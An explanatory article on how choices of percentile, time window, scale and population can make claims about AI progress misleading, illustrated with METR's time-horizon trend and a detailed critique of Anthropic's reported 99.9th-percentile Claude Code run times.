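# Cherry-picked percentiles and time windows in public claims about AI progress

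## What a claim about an AI trend consists of

Public discussion of artificial intelligence relies heavily on claims about the rate of progress, such as that AI systems can handle tasks twice as long as they could some months ago, or that progress has stalled. Anyone making such a claim reduces many measurements to one number and has to decide which measurements to include. Cherry-picking means reporting evidence that favours a conclusion while leaving out equally relevant evidence that would weaken it, whether or not this is intentional. It can make progress look faster than most of the data supports, or hide progress.

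A small invented data set can produce both effects. Suppose an AI agent (a program that works through a job in many steps without waiting for a person) completes ten tasks in January and ten in July, and someone records how many minutes it worked on each.

| Month | Minutes on each of ten tasks, shortest to longest |
|---|---|
| January | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 8, 12, 20 |
| July | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 8, 16, 40 |

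One observer reports "no change", because the median is 5 minutes in both months. Another reports "doubled", because the longest task went from 20 minutes to 40. Both have read the data correctly. The mean rises 36%, from 6.6 minutes in January to 9.0 in July, although only the last two of the ten entries changed.

### Quantity, population and time window

Anyone who reports a trend makes up to six choices, often without noticing: the quantity measured, the population, the statistic, the start and end dates, the scale, and the curve fitted to the points.

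The invented example measures the agent's own working time, not the time a person would need for the same tasks. The two can move in opposite directions. An agent that gets faster spends fewer minutes on the same task, so a falling run time may be a sign of progress.

Much of the public argument concerns the "time horizon" of AI models, which METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures in human time. *How do you measure an AI boom?*, an article in The Indian Express, described AI researchers and Wall Street investors poring over METR's chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or tapering off.

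A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people on tasks that ranged from picking a shell script out of four file names (3 seconds) to speeding up a trading program with custom graphics-chip code (8 hours). They ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted an S-shaped curve, p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where p is the chance of success, t the human time, h the horizon, β the steepness of the curve and σ the logistic function. Because σ(0) is one half, the model's predicted success rate is 50% when t equals h. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish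 a task that takes a human two hours in well under an hour.

The population is the group of users, tasks, models or other subjects that the measurements cover. For a time horizon, it includes the people whose completion times determine how long each task is. When Kwa and colleagues compared people fixing issues in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it. A model that solves those issues could therefore have a horizon of one hour based on the maintainers' times, or many hours based on the contractors'.

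The set of tasks can also change partway through a trend. METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite in January 2026 and could not directly compare growth rates on the two suites over the whole period, because it had not re-tested the models from before 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a further update in November, adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. This description of the new tasks comes from MIT Technology Review, as cited in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

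The time window is the pair of dates between which someone measures the change. If the longest task for the agent in the invented example had been 45 minutes in April, that length would have fallen from April to July but doubled from January to July.

### Means, medians and percentiles

A percentile is the value below which a given share of the observations falls. The 50th percentile is the median, or middle value. One observation in a thousand lies above the 99.9th percentile, so a data set needs roughly a thousand observations to have any in that range, and far more to estimate the percentile reliably.

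Ten observations are too few to determine even the 90th percentile precisely. One textbook convention takes the midpoint between the ninth and tenth values, which gives 16 minutes in January and 28 in July, a rise of 75%. A common software default goes only a tenth of the way from the ninth value to the tenth, which gives 12.8 and 18.4 minutes, a rise of 44%. Both conventions give a median of 5 minutes for each list. They differ at the 90th percentile because the highest values are far apart.

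A mean can also be arithmetic or geometric. The arithmetic mean of a one-hour and a four-hour attempt is two and a half hours. The geometric mean, the square root of 1 × 4, is two hours, and it gives less weight to the occasional very slow attempt. METR uses the geometric mean to combine the times of several people who completed the same task, and has estimated that the arithmetic mean would raise those averages by about 25%. Either is defensible, but a trend should use the same one throughout.

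### Doubling time and yearly factor

The doubling time is how long a quantity growing at a constant percentage rate takes to double. For a rise between two dates,

T = days / log2(end value / start value)

The log2 of a ratio is the number of doublings in it, so log2 of 8 is 3, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If a measure rises from 15 minutes to 120 minutes in 600 days, the ratio is 8, which is three doublings, so the doubling time T is 200 days. The yearly factor, the multiple by which the measure grows in a year, is 2^(365/T), which in this example is 2^1.825, or about 3.5.

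A doubling time in days and a yearly growth factor hold the same information but leave different impressions. Halving the doubling time from 200 days to 100 squares the yearly factor, raising it from about 3.5 to about 12.6. A writer can therefore make the same change of pace sound dramatic by quoting yearly factors or modest by quoting doubling times.

The formula uses only the first and last values. If the final measurement had been 90 minutes instead of 120, T would be 232 days and the yearly factor would be 3.0. The formula also gives a doubling time whenever the later value is larger, even if the entire rise happened in one jump. For the longest task in the invented data, the doubling time is about six months. The median has no doubling time because it didn't change, so the ratio is 1 and log2 of 1 is zero.

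### The scale and the fitted curve

Equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal ratios, rather than equal differences as on an ordinary axis, so the step from 1 minute to 2 is as tall as the step from 5 hours to 10. Growth at a constant percentage rate therefore appears as a straight line, whereas on an ordinary axis it curves upward ever more steeply.

METR has a practical reason to prefer the logarithmic version. The tasks in its first suite ran from 1 second to around 30 hours. On an ordinary axis ten centimetres tall, a one-minute task would sit about a twentieth of a millimetre above the bottom, and every model from before 2023 would be hard to distinguish from zero. On a logarithmic axis of the same height, each doubling takes up about six millimetres. The same measurements can therefore look like a sudden surge on the ordinary axis and steady growth on the logarithmic one.

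Real measurements never fall exactly on a line, so an analyst has to choose one. Least-squares fitting picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances from the points. A miss of 2 units therefore counts four times as much as a miss of 1, and a single far-off point can pull the line noticeably, especially near the start or end of the period. Kwa and colleagues fitted such a line to the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date and got a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249. That interval corresponds to growth by a factor of about 2.8 to 4.4 per year.

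The slope of this line is much better established than the height of any point on it. If METR had overestimated all its human times by the same factor, every point would be too high by the same distance and the slope would not change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Errors that vary with task length could still change the slope. For example, ErnestScribbler notes that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, which the available data could not test.

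A claim about one model needs more caution than a claim about the long run. METR gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A reported lead of 10% or 20% over another model is well within that noise, even though comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest.

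Fitting a straight line on a logarithmic scale also assumes that growth is exponential. METR compared exponential growth with two alternatives for models up to March 2025, a constant gain per year and a curve that accelerates toward infinity at a finite date, and found that the exponential fitted much better. A curve that eventually levels off is harder to rule out, because its early part looks exponential and small differences in the early data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. METR leaves that curve aside because it has seen no sign of slowing, which is a fair reason to describe past growth as exponential but a weaker reason to extend the trend far ahead.

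Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody can settle whether AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" without a vertical axis on which one unit always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for heat, and that no such scale exists for AI capability. Fithian (2026) offers some evidence for this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes barely get more difficult for AI as they get longer. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A doubling time measured over that easier range would probably be short for reasons that have little to do with the pace of research.

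Doubling times are still meaningful. It can be accurate to say that the tasks are twice as long, but the chart does not support the further claim that the models are twice as good.

### False, unrepresentative and openly labelled numbers

A claim that the median task length in the invented data had doubled would be false, and a reader could catch the error by checking the two lists. "The agent now works twice as long as in January" is harder to challenge, because a fact-checker would find that it rests on a correct pair of numbers, 20 and 40 minutes. Yet eight of the ten durations are unchanged. "The longest task went from 20 minutes to 40 while the median stayed at 5" uses the same pair without misleading readers about the typical task.

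OpenAI published a real case of this open labelling in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how its researchers use coding agents. At list prices, the median researcher's daily usage reached $2,400 in October 2026, up 62% from September, and the 90th percentile reached $23,000, up 105%. With the 105% alone, a reader might conclude that usage had doubled across the company. With both figures it is clear that the middle rose quickly and the heavy users pulled away, from about 7.6 times the median to about 9.6 times. (Both figures still cover a single month, which is a very short window.)

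True but unrepresentative numbers deserve the most attention because ordinary checking does not catch them. Even a number that was clearly labelled when first published can become misleading. Anthropic's 99.9th percentile of run times for Claude Code, its coding agent, is an extreme by definition, but readers can mistake it for a typical run time if people repeat the number without the label.

Whether a selection amounts to cherry-picking depends on the question. An engineer deciding when to cut off runaway jobs needs the longest runs, while someone asking what an ordinary user gets needs the median. If the question is whether agents can sustain longer work at all, answering "no change" in the invented example is cherry-picking, because it leaves out the 40-minute task. People can cherry-pick without bad faith. They often report the first statistic their software printed, or the only one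 in the press release, and this misleads readers as much as a deliberate choice would.

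## How the top of a distribution can grow while the middle stays still

In the invented data, the longest task doubled in length while the median stayed at 5 minutes. The same can happen in data sets with millions of observations, either because the whole distribution spreads out around an unchanged middle or because a small group of unusual users or tasks becomes more common.

### A wider spread around the same median

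A common first model for run times is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. If μ is the mean of those logarithms and σ their standard deviation, the p-th percentile x_p satisfies

ln x_p = μ + z_p σ

Here z_p is the point on a standard bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the mean, that has p percent of the curve below it. It is 0 for the median, 1.28 for the 90th percentile, 2.33 for the 99th and 3.09 for the 99.9th. The median is therefore exp(μ), and undoing the logarithm gives

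x_p = median × exp(z_p σ)

If the spread widens by Δσ and the median stays the same, each percentile is multiplied by exp(z_p Δσ). This multiplier is 1 at the median and larger at higher percentiles.

For example, suppose an agent's median run time stays at 1 minute while σ rises from 1.1 to 1.3. A run one standard deviation above the median would then last 3.7 minutes instead of 3.0.

| Statistic | Before (minutes) | After (minutes) | Change | Headline it would support |
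|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.24 | 0.19 | −23% | "Agents finish quick jobs in three quarters of the time" |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% | "No change in how long agents work" |
| Mean | 1.8 | 2.3 | +27% | "Average run up by a quarter" |
| 90th percentile | 4.1 | 5.3 | +29% | "Longer runs up by nearly a third" |
| 99th percentile | 12.9 | 20.6 | +59% | "Long runs up by more than half" |
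| 99.9th percentile | 29.9 | 55.6 | +86% | "Longest runs have nearly doubled" |

Every headline in the table is accurate, and all of them describe the same change. If that change took a year, the doubling time would be about 13 months at the 99.9th percentile, 18 months at the 99th and 32 months at the 90th, while the median would have no doubling time. A writer who wanted to say "doubled" could cite the 99.97th percentile. Counting runs longer than half an hour would show an even bigger increase, because their share rises about 4.5-fold, from 1 to 4.5 in 1,000.

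Real run times fit the lognormal model up to about the 90th percentile. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, describes a week of GitHub Copilot use in June 2026, with 3.2 million users and 95 million turns. A turn is one stretch of work by a coding agent, from the user's instruction until the agent stops or someone interrupts it. The median turn lasted 63 seconds, the 75th percentile was 163 seconds and the 90th was 392. Solving the formula for σ gives 1.40 from the 75th percentile and 1.42 from the 90th, so one lognormal curve describes both. That curve would put the mean at about 170 seconds, but the actual mean was 396, longer than nine turns in ten, so the longest turns must be much longer than the curve predicts. These figures may be averages over each session's turns rather than single turns, since the paper's table gives 4.5 model calls for the median turn and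 its text gives 3.

### A small group that grows

A tail that heavy can come from mixing two kinds of user. If a share w of all runs comes from heavy users and the rest from ordinary users, then

share of all runs above t = w × (heavy users' share above t) + (1 − w) × (ordinary users' share above t)

For a large enough t, the second term is practically zero. If the heavy users' share of runs then triples, the share of all runs above t triples too, although neither group is doing anything new.

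When the share of observations in the upper tail grows, how far a high percentile rises depends on how quickly the tail thins out. In a power-law tail, the share of observations above x is c·x^(−α), so doubling x divides the share by 2^α. Suppose the 99.9th percentile starts at q, so c·q^(−α) = 0.001. If the constant later rises to C and the percentile moves to r·q, then C·(r·q)^(−α) = 0.001. Setting the two left-hand sides equal gives C = c·r^α. For the percentile to rise by a factor of r, the share of observations above q therefore has to rise by a factor of r^α.

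With α = 1.5, doubling the 99.9th percentile takes 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as many runs above the old value. Out of every 1,000 runs, one used to exceed that value and now almost three do, while the other 997 can stay as they were. With α = 1, two runs in 1,000 would be enough. A heavier tail has a smaller α, so it takes fewer additional long runs to move the percentile.

Many published exponents are for the density, which describes how common values near x are, rather than for the share above x. *Scaling laws in complex component systems as consequences of heterogeneous sampling* (2026) derives that share by integrating the density from x upward, which lowers the exponent by one. The worked example in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* has a density exponent of 2.5, which corresponds to α = 1.5 in the notation used here.

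The power law is also a model, and it often holds only in the tail. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) warn that large fluctuations among the rare, large values make a power law hard to detect, and that the usual straight-line fits can give quite wrong exponents. Any estimate of how many additional long runs produced a given rise is therefore rough.

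A reader can still get some idea of the cause by comparing several percentiles. When a group with a power-law tail grows, the 99.9th and 99.99th percentiles rise by the same factor, provided both lie in that group's part of the distribution. In the lognormal example, the 99.9th percentile rises by 86% and the 99.99th by 110%, a difference that a reader can't see from only one percentile.

### Composition effects

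A composition effect is a change in a statistic caused only by a change in the mix of people or tasks. Suppose ordinary users' runs all end within 10 minutes, while 20% of heavy users' runs last more than 10 minutes, 10% more than 20 and 5% more than 40. In the second month, heavy users' share of runs doubles and nothing else changes. In the third month, all heavy users' runs become twice as long, but new ordinary users cut heavy users' share of runs to 0.5%.

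| Month | Heavy users' share of all runs | Their runs over 20 minutes | Their runs over 40 minutes | 99.9th percentile, all runs | 99.9th percentile with heavy users held at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 5% | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 2 | 2% | 10% | 5% | 40 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 3 | 0.5% | 20% | 10% | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |

In month 1, 10% of 1% is one run in 1,000, so the 99.9th percentile is 20 minutes. In month 2, 5% of 2% is also one run in 1,000, and the 99.9th percentile is 40 minutes. It has doubled without any change in either group. The median barely changes, moving at most from the 50.5th to the 51st percentile of the ordinary users' runs.

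In month 3, by contrast, the overall percentile falls by half even though the heavy users' runs double in length. Concluding from this fall that agents were working for shorter stretches would be the same mistake as concluding from month 2 that they were working for longer.

The last column keeps the mix fixed, which removes the composition effect and shows the heavy users' change in the month it happened. A fixed mix is less suitable for measuring the total amount of long-running agent work, because the arrival of more heavy users adds to that total.

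A less clear-cut example comes from the Copilot data, where Liu, Qiu and colleagues sort users into five types. The "deep-loop" users, 9.2% of the total, have a median of 20 tool calls per turn, against 6.2 for the next highest type. They are relatively more active at weekends, which the paper gives as the reason overall tool calls per turn are higher then.

That is probably only part of the explanation. Weekend sessions are also more intensive at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, which a small group of users could not easily shift, and elsewhere the paper suggests that developers take on more ambitious tasks when nobody interrupts them. The sorting depends partly on how many tools people use per turn, so a developer who happened to run long jobs that week could count as a deep-loop user. Comparing the same people on weekdays and at weekends would separate the two explanations better.

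### How uncertain an extreme percentile is

Among 10,000 observations, only about 10 lie above the 99.9th percentile. Even if the users and the agent stay the same, the number above the true percentile varies between samples with a standard deviation of about √10, or 3.2, so any count from 4 to 16 would be unsurprising.

*Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* (2018) describes a way of turning this into a confidence interval. The analyst sorts the n observations and takes the values at the ranks

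n × (p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n))

with p written as a fraction and one added to the upper rank. For the 99.9th percentile of 10,000 observations, the 95% interval runs from the 17th-largest value to the 4th-largest. In the lognormal example with σ = 1.1, where the true percentile is 30 minutes, those two values would typically be about 25 and 41 minutes.

The standard error of a percentile is approximately √(p(1 − p)/n) divided by the density of observations at that point. The numerator shrinks toward the tail, but the density shrinks faster, so the standard error grows. With 10,000 runs and σ = 1.1, it is about 1.4% of the value at the median, 1.9% at the 90th percentile, 4% at the 99th and 10% at the 99.9th. If there were 10,000 independent runs in each period, the 86% rise in the first table would have a 95% interval of roughly 36% to 154%, which is good evidence that the value rose but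 leaves the size of the rise uncertain.

The single longest run is an even worse measure because, unlike a percentile, it tends to grow with the number of runs. For the same distribution, the longest of 1,000 runs is typically about 34 minutes and the longest of 10,000 is about 66, so a tenfold increase in usage would nearly double the record by itself. Something similar can happen with the best score among a growing number of AI models.

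All of these intervals assume independent observations, and runs by the same person are not independent. Someone with a slow test suite produces slow runs all week. If each of the users contributes m observations, and ρ measures how alike one user's observations are (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), then clustering multiplies the variance of an average by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The same correction works for a percentile if one applies it to whether each run exceeds that percentile. For 10,000 runs by 200 users, 50 each, with ρ = 0.1, the factor is 5.9, so the data hold about as much information as 1,700 independent runs, and the standard error at the 99.9th percentile rises from 10% to about 25%. With different users in the two periods, the 95% interval around the 86% rise would then include no rise. The approximation is crude with so few effective observations in the tail, but a better method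 would not remove the uncertainty. The calculation also assumes that every user contributes the same number of runs, which *Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* calls unrealistic, and variation in that number adds to the error.

*Large-Scale Online Experimentation with Quantile Metrics* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) studied page load times at LinkedIn, where a member with a fast device and connection tends to get fast pages every time. In the median case, treating the page loads as independent understated the standard deviation of a percentile by 74%, so the true value was nearly four times the estimate. A test meant to raise false alarms 5% of the time would have raised them 61% of the time.

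Their reference method, the bootstrap, avoids this by resampling members instead of page loads. The analyst draws as many members as there were originally, allowing repeats, and recalculates the percentile from all of their page loads. The analyst does this many times, and the spread of the results estimates the error. The same procedure would work for agent runs if the data record which user started each one.

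The raw count of observations can therefore be misleading. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) released about 430,000 tool calls from their own use of coding agents. Liu, Qiu and colleagues put the number of developers at 43, which gives an average of 10,000 calls each. The top 0.1% is 430 calls, and a single developer with an unusually slow build could have made all of them. TraceLab is useful for its purpose, which is to help engineers design systems for serving such agents, but its extreme percentiles would be a poor guide to coding agents in general.

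The Copilot data has 95 million turns, so about 95,000 lie above the 99.9th percentile, and random error should be small even after allowing for clustering. But more data doesn't make a percentile more typical of users, because any percentile taken over turns gives heavier users more weight. The median user had 11 turns that week and the 90th-percentile user had 74, so the second user gets nearly seven times the weight of the first.

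### When the tail is the right statistic

Engineers have good reason to care more about a computing system's slowest responses than its median response. *The Tail at Scale*, an article about large web services such as Google's, describes a server that usually answers in 10 milliseconds but takes a second once in 100 requests. If a user's request needs answers from 100 such servers at once, the chance that all of them are fast is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The other 63% of requests take at least a second, so most users experience a delay that is rare on each server and doesn't show up in its median.

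The remedies also mainly affect the tail. In a Google benchmark that read 1,000 values spread over 100 servers, engineers sent a second copy of any request still unanswered after 10 milliseconds. This cut the 99.9th-percentile latency from 1,800 milliseconds to 74 and added only 2% more requests. Quoting the 99.9th percentile here isn't cherry-picking, because the engineers set out to fix long waits.

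Reporting only the middle of a distribution can mislead. Liu, Sun and colleagues imagine one website that loads every page in half a second and another that loads 90% of its pages instantly and 10% in five seconds. Both have the same mean, and the second has the better median, but its users repeatedly wait five seconds for a page. The 90th percentile and above would show these slow loads.

Worst-case risk is similar, because rare events can cause most of the harm. C2ES's *A Climate of Extreme Weather Events* notes that extreme floods and long droughts cause far more damage than average rainfall. A modest shift in the middle can also change the extremes a great deal. According to the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, higher average precipitation alone could turn a 100-year flood into a 25-year flood, raising its yearly chance from 1% to 4%. The panel adds that short historical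 records leave the frequency of such extremes very uncertain even in a stable climate, so the tail can be hard to measure well even when it is the right thing to measure.

New uses also tend to appear first in the tail, since a few adventurous users usually try something before most people do. For this reason, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) pays particular attention to the longest runs of Claude Code. A rise in the 99.9th percentile can be an early sign of a wider change, but some unusual uses never spread, and readers cannot tell from the percentile alone whether a new use will.

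Readers can't work out typical performance from a high percentile alone. In the lognormal example, the 99.9th percentile rose from 30 minutes to just over 55 while the median stayed at 1 minute. It would have risen by the same amount if every run had become 86% longer, which would have raised the median to 1.86 minutes and left σ at 1.1. The same rise would also have occurred if σ had increased to 1.5 and the median had fallen to 0.54 minutes, making the typical run 46% shorter.

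## The 99.9th percentile of Claude Code run times

On 18 February 2026, Anthropic published a study of Claude Code that included both the median and the 99.9th percentile of the agent's run times. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable. On the discussion site Hacker News, one reader soon accused the company of cherry-picking and another called the result data mining.

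### What counts as a turn

Anthropic measures each run from when Claude begins working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The percentile covers all interactive use of Claude Code, where a person gives the instructions, and Anthropic plots it as a seven-day rolling average. The study also looks at agents that other companies have built on Claude, but Anthropic has no run times for them because it could not reliably link their separate requests into longer stretches of work.

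By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action. Anthropic doesn't specify in the main text whether time spent waiting for permission counts towards a turn's length. If it does, a turn will be long whenever a developer goes to lunch without answering. Turn lengths also depend on how an analyst treats automatic messages. In the Claude Code logs behind *TraceDance* (2026), people wrote 74.8% of the messages labelled as user input, and the software generated the rest, including reminders and instructions for particular skills. Starting a new turn at each software-generated message would split some long runs into several short ones.

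Excluding non-interactive use could also change the percentile. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a follow-up from June, also excludes it and describes it as a substantial share of activity. The 99.9th percentile for all Claude Code use would be higher than the published one if many of the excluded runs are overnight jobs, and lower if most are brief scripted calls.

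### The summary and the body text

The first finding in Anthropic's summary is that "Claude Code is working autonomously for longer". In the same bullet point, Anthropic says that the time before Claude stops nearly doubled in three months among the longest-running sessions, from 25 to 45 minutes. It gives neither the median nor the percentile there, so a reader can't tell whether "longest-running" refers to one turn in ten or one in a thousand.

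Anthropic supplies the missing details in the body text, which gives the percentile, the median and the median's narrow range of 40 to 55 seconds, and refers readers to a PDF appendix for the other percentiles. By the standard used for the invented data, this is an openly labelled extreme. But the summary's opening claim sounds like a description of ordinary use, although it is true of only a very small share of turns.

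"Sessions" is also the wrong word for what Anthropic measured. A session can contain many turns, plus the time between them when the user is reading, thinking or away. In the traces that Zhu and colleagues released, this human time makes up 91.6% of session time, an average of 6.8 hours out of 7.5. In the GitHub Copilot data, Liu, Qiu and colleagues report a 90th percentile of nearly three hours for sessions and six and a half minutes for turns. Sessions could double in length just because people took longer breaks.

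The summary also omits a decline reported in the body text, where the 99.9th percentile had fallen somewhat since mid-January. A later paragraph puts it at about 42 minutes, so it was probably below 45 again by the time Anthropic announced a rise to "over 45 minutes".

### The size of the rise

A rise in the 99.9th percentile from 25 to 45 minutes is a factor of 1.8. If turn lengths have a power-law tail of index 1.5, the share of turns above 25 minutes would have to grow by a factor of 1.8^1.5, or about 2.4, from 0.10% to about 0.24%.

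Anthropic hasn't published the index in its main text, but other Claude Code data give a rough check. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, from a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams, puts the 99th percentile of run times at 27 minutes and the 99.9th at 94. The share of runs above a given length therefore falls tenfold when that length increases 3.5-fold, which gives an index of log 10 / log 3.5, or about 1.8. With that index, the share above 25 minutes would have reached about 0.30%.

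Either way, only one or two more turns in every 1,000 lasted longer than 25 minutes. If long turns were spread evenly among users, a developer who gives an agent 74 instructions a week, like the 90th-percentile Copilot user, would have gone from one such turn every three months to one about every five weeks.

The dates matter as much as the percentile. Anthropic's chart caption places the starting value in late September and the value above 45 minutes in early January, about 100 days later, which gives a doubling time of 100 / log2(45/25), or 118 days (about four months). If the 42 minutes is the mid-February figure, the period is about 140 days and the doubling time is 140 / log2(42/25), or 187 days (about six months).

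These are equivalent to yearly growth factors of about 8.5 and 3.9. Adding six more weeks of data, during which the percentile fell by about 7%, cut the yearly factor by more than half. Anthropic gives no doubling time for this measure in its main text, and the period is too short to extrapolate one.

### New users and the holidays

Anthropic argues that the tail is the more revealing part of the data because the longest turns come from the most ambitious uses and show where autonomy is heading. The tail also matters in practice because, if the published Copilot figures describe single turns, it accounts for most of the time agents spend working. Turns in the shorter half last at most 63 seconds, those in the next quarter at most 163 and those in the next 15% at most 392. Together they contribute at most 131 seconds to the mean of 396, so the longest tenth of turns accounts for at least two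 thirds of the total time.

Anthropic says the flat median is to be expected in a fast-growing product, since new users are less likely to give Claude full autonomy. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions they do so in over 40%. Anthropic notes that part of this difference may come from people changing the default settings to suit their preferences.

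New users could hide a change in the median. Suppose every user's median turn was 45 seconds at first. Established users' median then rises to 64 seconds, and newcomers with a median of 32 seconds come to account for half of all turns. If both groups' run times are lognormal with the same spread, the overall median is √(64 × 32), which is still about 45 seconds. The published median would not show that established users' typical turn had become over 40% longer.

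This example requires established users' turns to be twice as long as newcomers', and the evidence for a gap that large is mixed. In Anthropic's June study, each prompt from a novice led to about 5 actions by Claude, compared with 12 for an expert. With controls for the type of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, the difference shrank to 9% per step on a five-point expertise scale, or about 41% from bottom to top. The scale also measures how well people know the task, rather than how long they have used Claude Code.

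A Hacker News reader, louiereederson, suggested testing Anthropic's explanation for the flat median directly by calculating the percentiles separately for users who joined at different times. Anthropic has already sorted users by experience for its approval and interruption figures, so it could presumably do the same for run times. Until it does, the explanation is plausible but untested.

The growing user base is also one of Anthropic's explanations for the decline after mid-January. Willison (2026) quotes a company announcement from 12 February that weekly active users had doubled since the start of the year. If new users had made half of all turns but none longer than 45 minutes, the share of turns above that length would have halved. With a tail index of 1.5, the 99.9th percentile would then have dropped to about 28 minutes. A fall to 42 minutes requires the share to shrink by only about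 10%. If the total number of turns doubled along with the users, the number of turns longer than 45 minutes rose by about 80% while the percentile fell.

Anthropic also suggests that people went back from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined tasks at work. The Copilot data fit this explanation, since Liu, Qiu and colleagues found an average of 27 to 33 model calls per session at the weekend and 22 to 28 on weekdays. But if free time produces longer runs, the holidays also raised the early-January value, so the peak overstates the underlying trend. If newcomers caused the decline, the February value understates the trend instead. Anthropic thinks that both contributed, along with factors it hasn't identified, but doesn't say how much each did.

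### Model releases

Anthropic argues that if run times depended only on what the models could do, the percentile should have jumped with each new model. It rose smoothly instead, so the company infers that other causes contributed, including growing trust among heavy users, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product.

A better model could produce a gradual rise, which weakens the inference. A seven-day average spreads any jump over a week, and users don't all switch models on the same day. Jellyfish Research also thinks that people need time to find out what a new model can do.

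Jellyfish's data separate run times by model, and the 99.9th percentile for Claude Opus 4.6 stayed between roughly 70 and 100 minutes for about two months. It should have risen if growing trust in an unchanged model were lengthening the longest runs. This is only weak evidence against Anthropic's account, because the data come from a later period and a different group of users, and the most ambitious of those users may have moved to Opus 4.7 partway through.

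Accounts of Anthropic's chart also differ slightly on its last few weeks. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a slight decline from mid-January. Latent Space's *Anthropic's Agent Autonomy study* describes a dip as the user base doubled, then a rebound with the release of Opus 4.6. A rebound at a release would be evidence against the claim that model launches made no visible difference.

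Anthropic has not continued the series in its later work on Claude Code, so that work doesn't settle the matter. The June study, which covers about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, refers to the earlier run-time measure but reports actions per prompt instead.

### Generation speed and the lower percentiles

Another Hacker News reader, Havoc, objected that run time means little unless you control for how fast the model produces text. The same job might take six hours on a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, and 20 seconds on specialised hardware. Anthropic acknowledges a version of this problem in a footnote about a fast mode that makes Opus 4.6 generate output 2.5 times faster.

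Generation speed matters a lot when comparing products, but it probably doesn't explain the rise within Claude Code. In Copilot sessions with a single turn and some tool use, the model's processing took a median of 88% of the time. If slower generation had made the longest turns 80% longer, it should have lengthened ordinary turns almost as much, pushing the median from 45 seconds towards 80, but the median never went above 55. A commenter called dcre also replied that recent Claude models generate text at similar speeds, but gave no measurements.

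Heavy users could still have lengthened their runs by choosing higher effort settings. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) compares effort levels for a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, on the same 110 tasks in Claude Code. Runs averaged 31.3 actions at low effort and 54.4 at "xHigh", 74% more. The agent inspected its changes after the last edit in 67% of runs at xHigh, compared with 13% at low effort, and the number of unproductive actions at the end hardly differed, so the additional actions weren't all wasted. But a shift towards higher effort among a few heavy users could raise the 99.9th percentile without a new model or harder tasks.

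The commenter louiereederson found the result more suspect because the lower percentiles showed no clear trend. In reply to a similar complaint, bpodgursky said that most requests are quick questions or tiny fixes, so their run time depends on the task, not the model's limits. This is a good reason not to expect the median to rise as models improve. But it doesn't support the broader claim that Claude Code is working for longer, because by Anthropic's account these small requests took as long as before.

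The data pool was large, contrary to the complaint that it was small. Anthropic used all interactive Claude Code turns for this chart, and even the 500,000 completed turns it sampled elsewhere in the study would include 500 above the 99.9th percentile. Random error is therefore unlikely to explain the 80% rise. The short period is a more serious problem, especially since it ends just after the holidays.

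### Other measurements of long turns

Data from other sources show how much an extreme percentile depends on who is using the agent and how the analyst defines a turn.

| Data | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, all interactive use (Anthropic) | 45 s | – | – | under 25 to over 45 min | – |
| Claude Code, company data to April 2026 (Jellyfish Research) | 1 min | – | 27 min | 94 min | – |
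| GitHub Copilot, June 2026 (Liu, Qiu and colleagues) | 63 s | 6.5 min | – | – | 6.6 min |
| Claude Code and Codex, research traces (Zhu and colleagues) | 38 s | – | nearly 44 min | – | 4 min |

The medians are all close to a minute, but the longest runs differ much more. About one run in 100 lasts at least 44 minutes in the traces from Zhu and colleagues, compared with about one in 1,000 across Claude Code in January. The researchers and developers in these traces use agents heavily, averaging 11 tool calls per request, compared with 7.6 for Copilot. The run times in the traces also include time spent waiting for tools to finish, according to SyFI's *Trace Atlas*, a guide to the same data.

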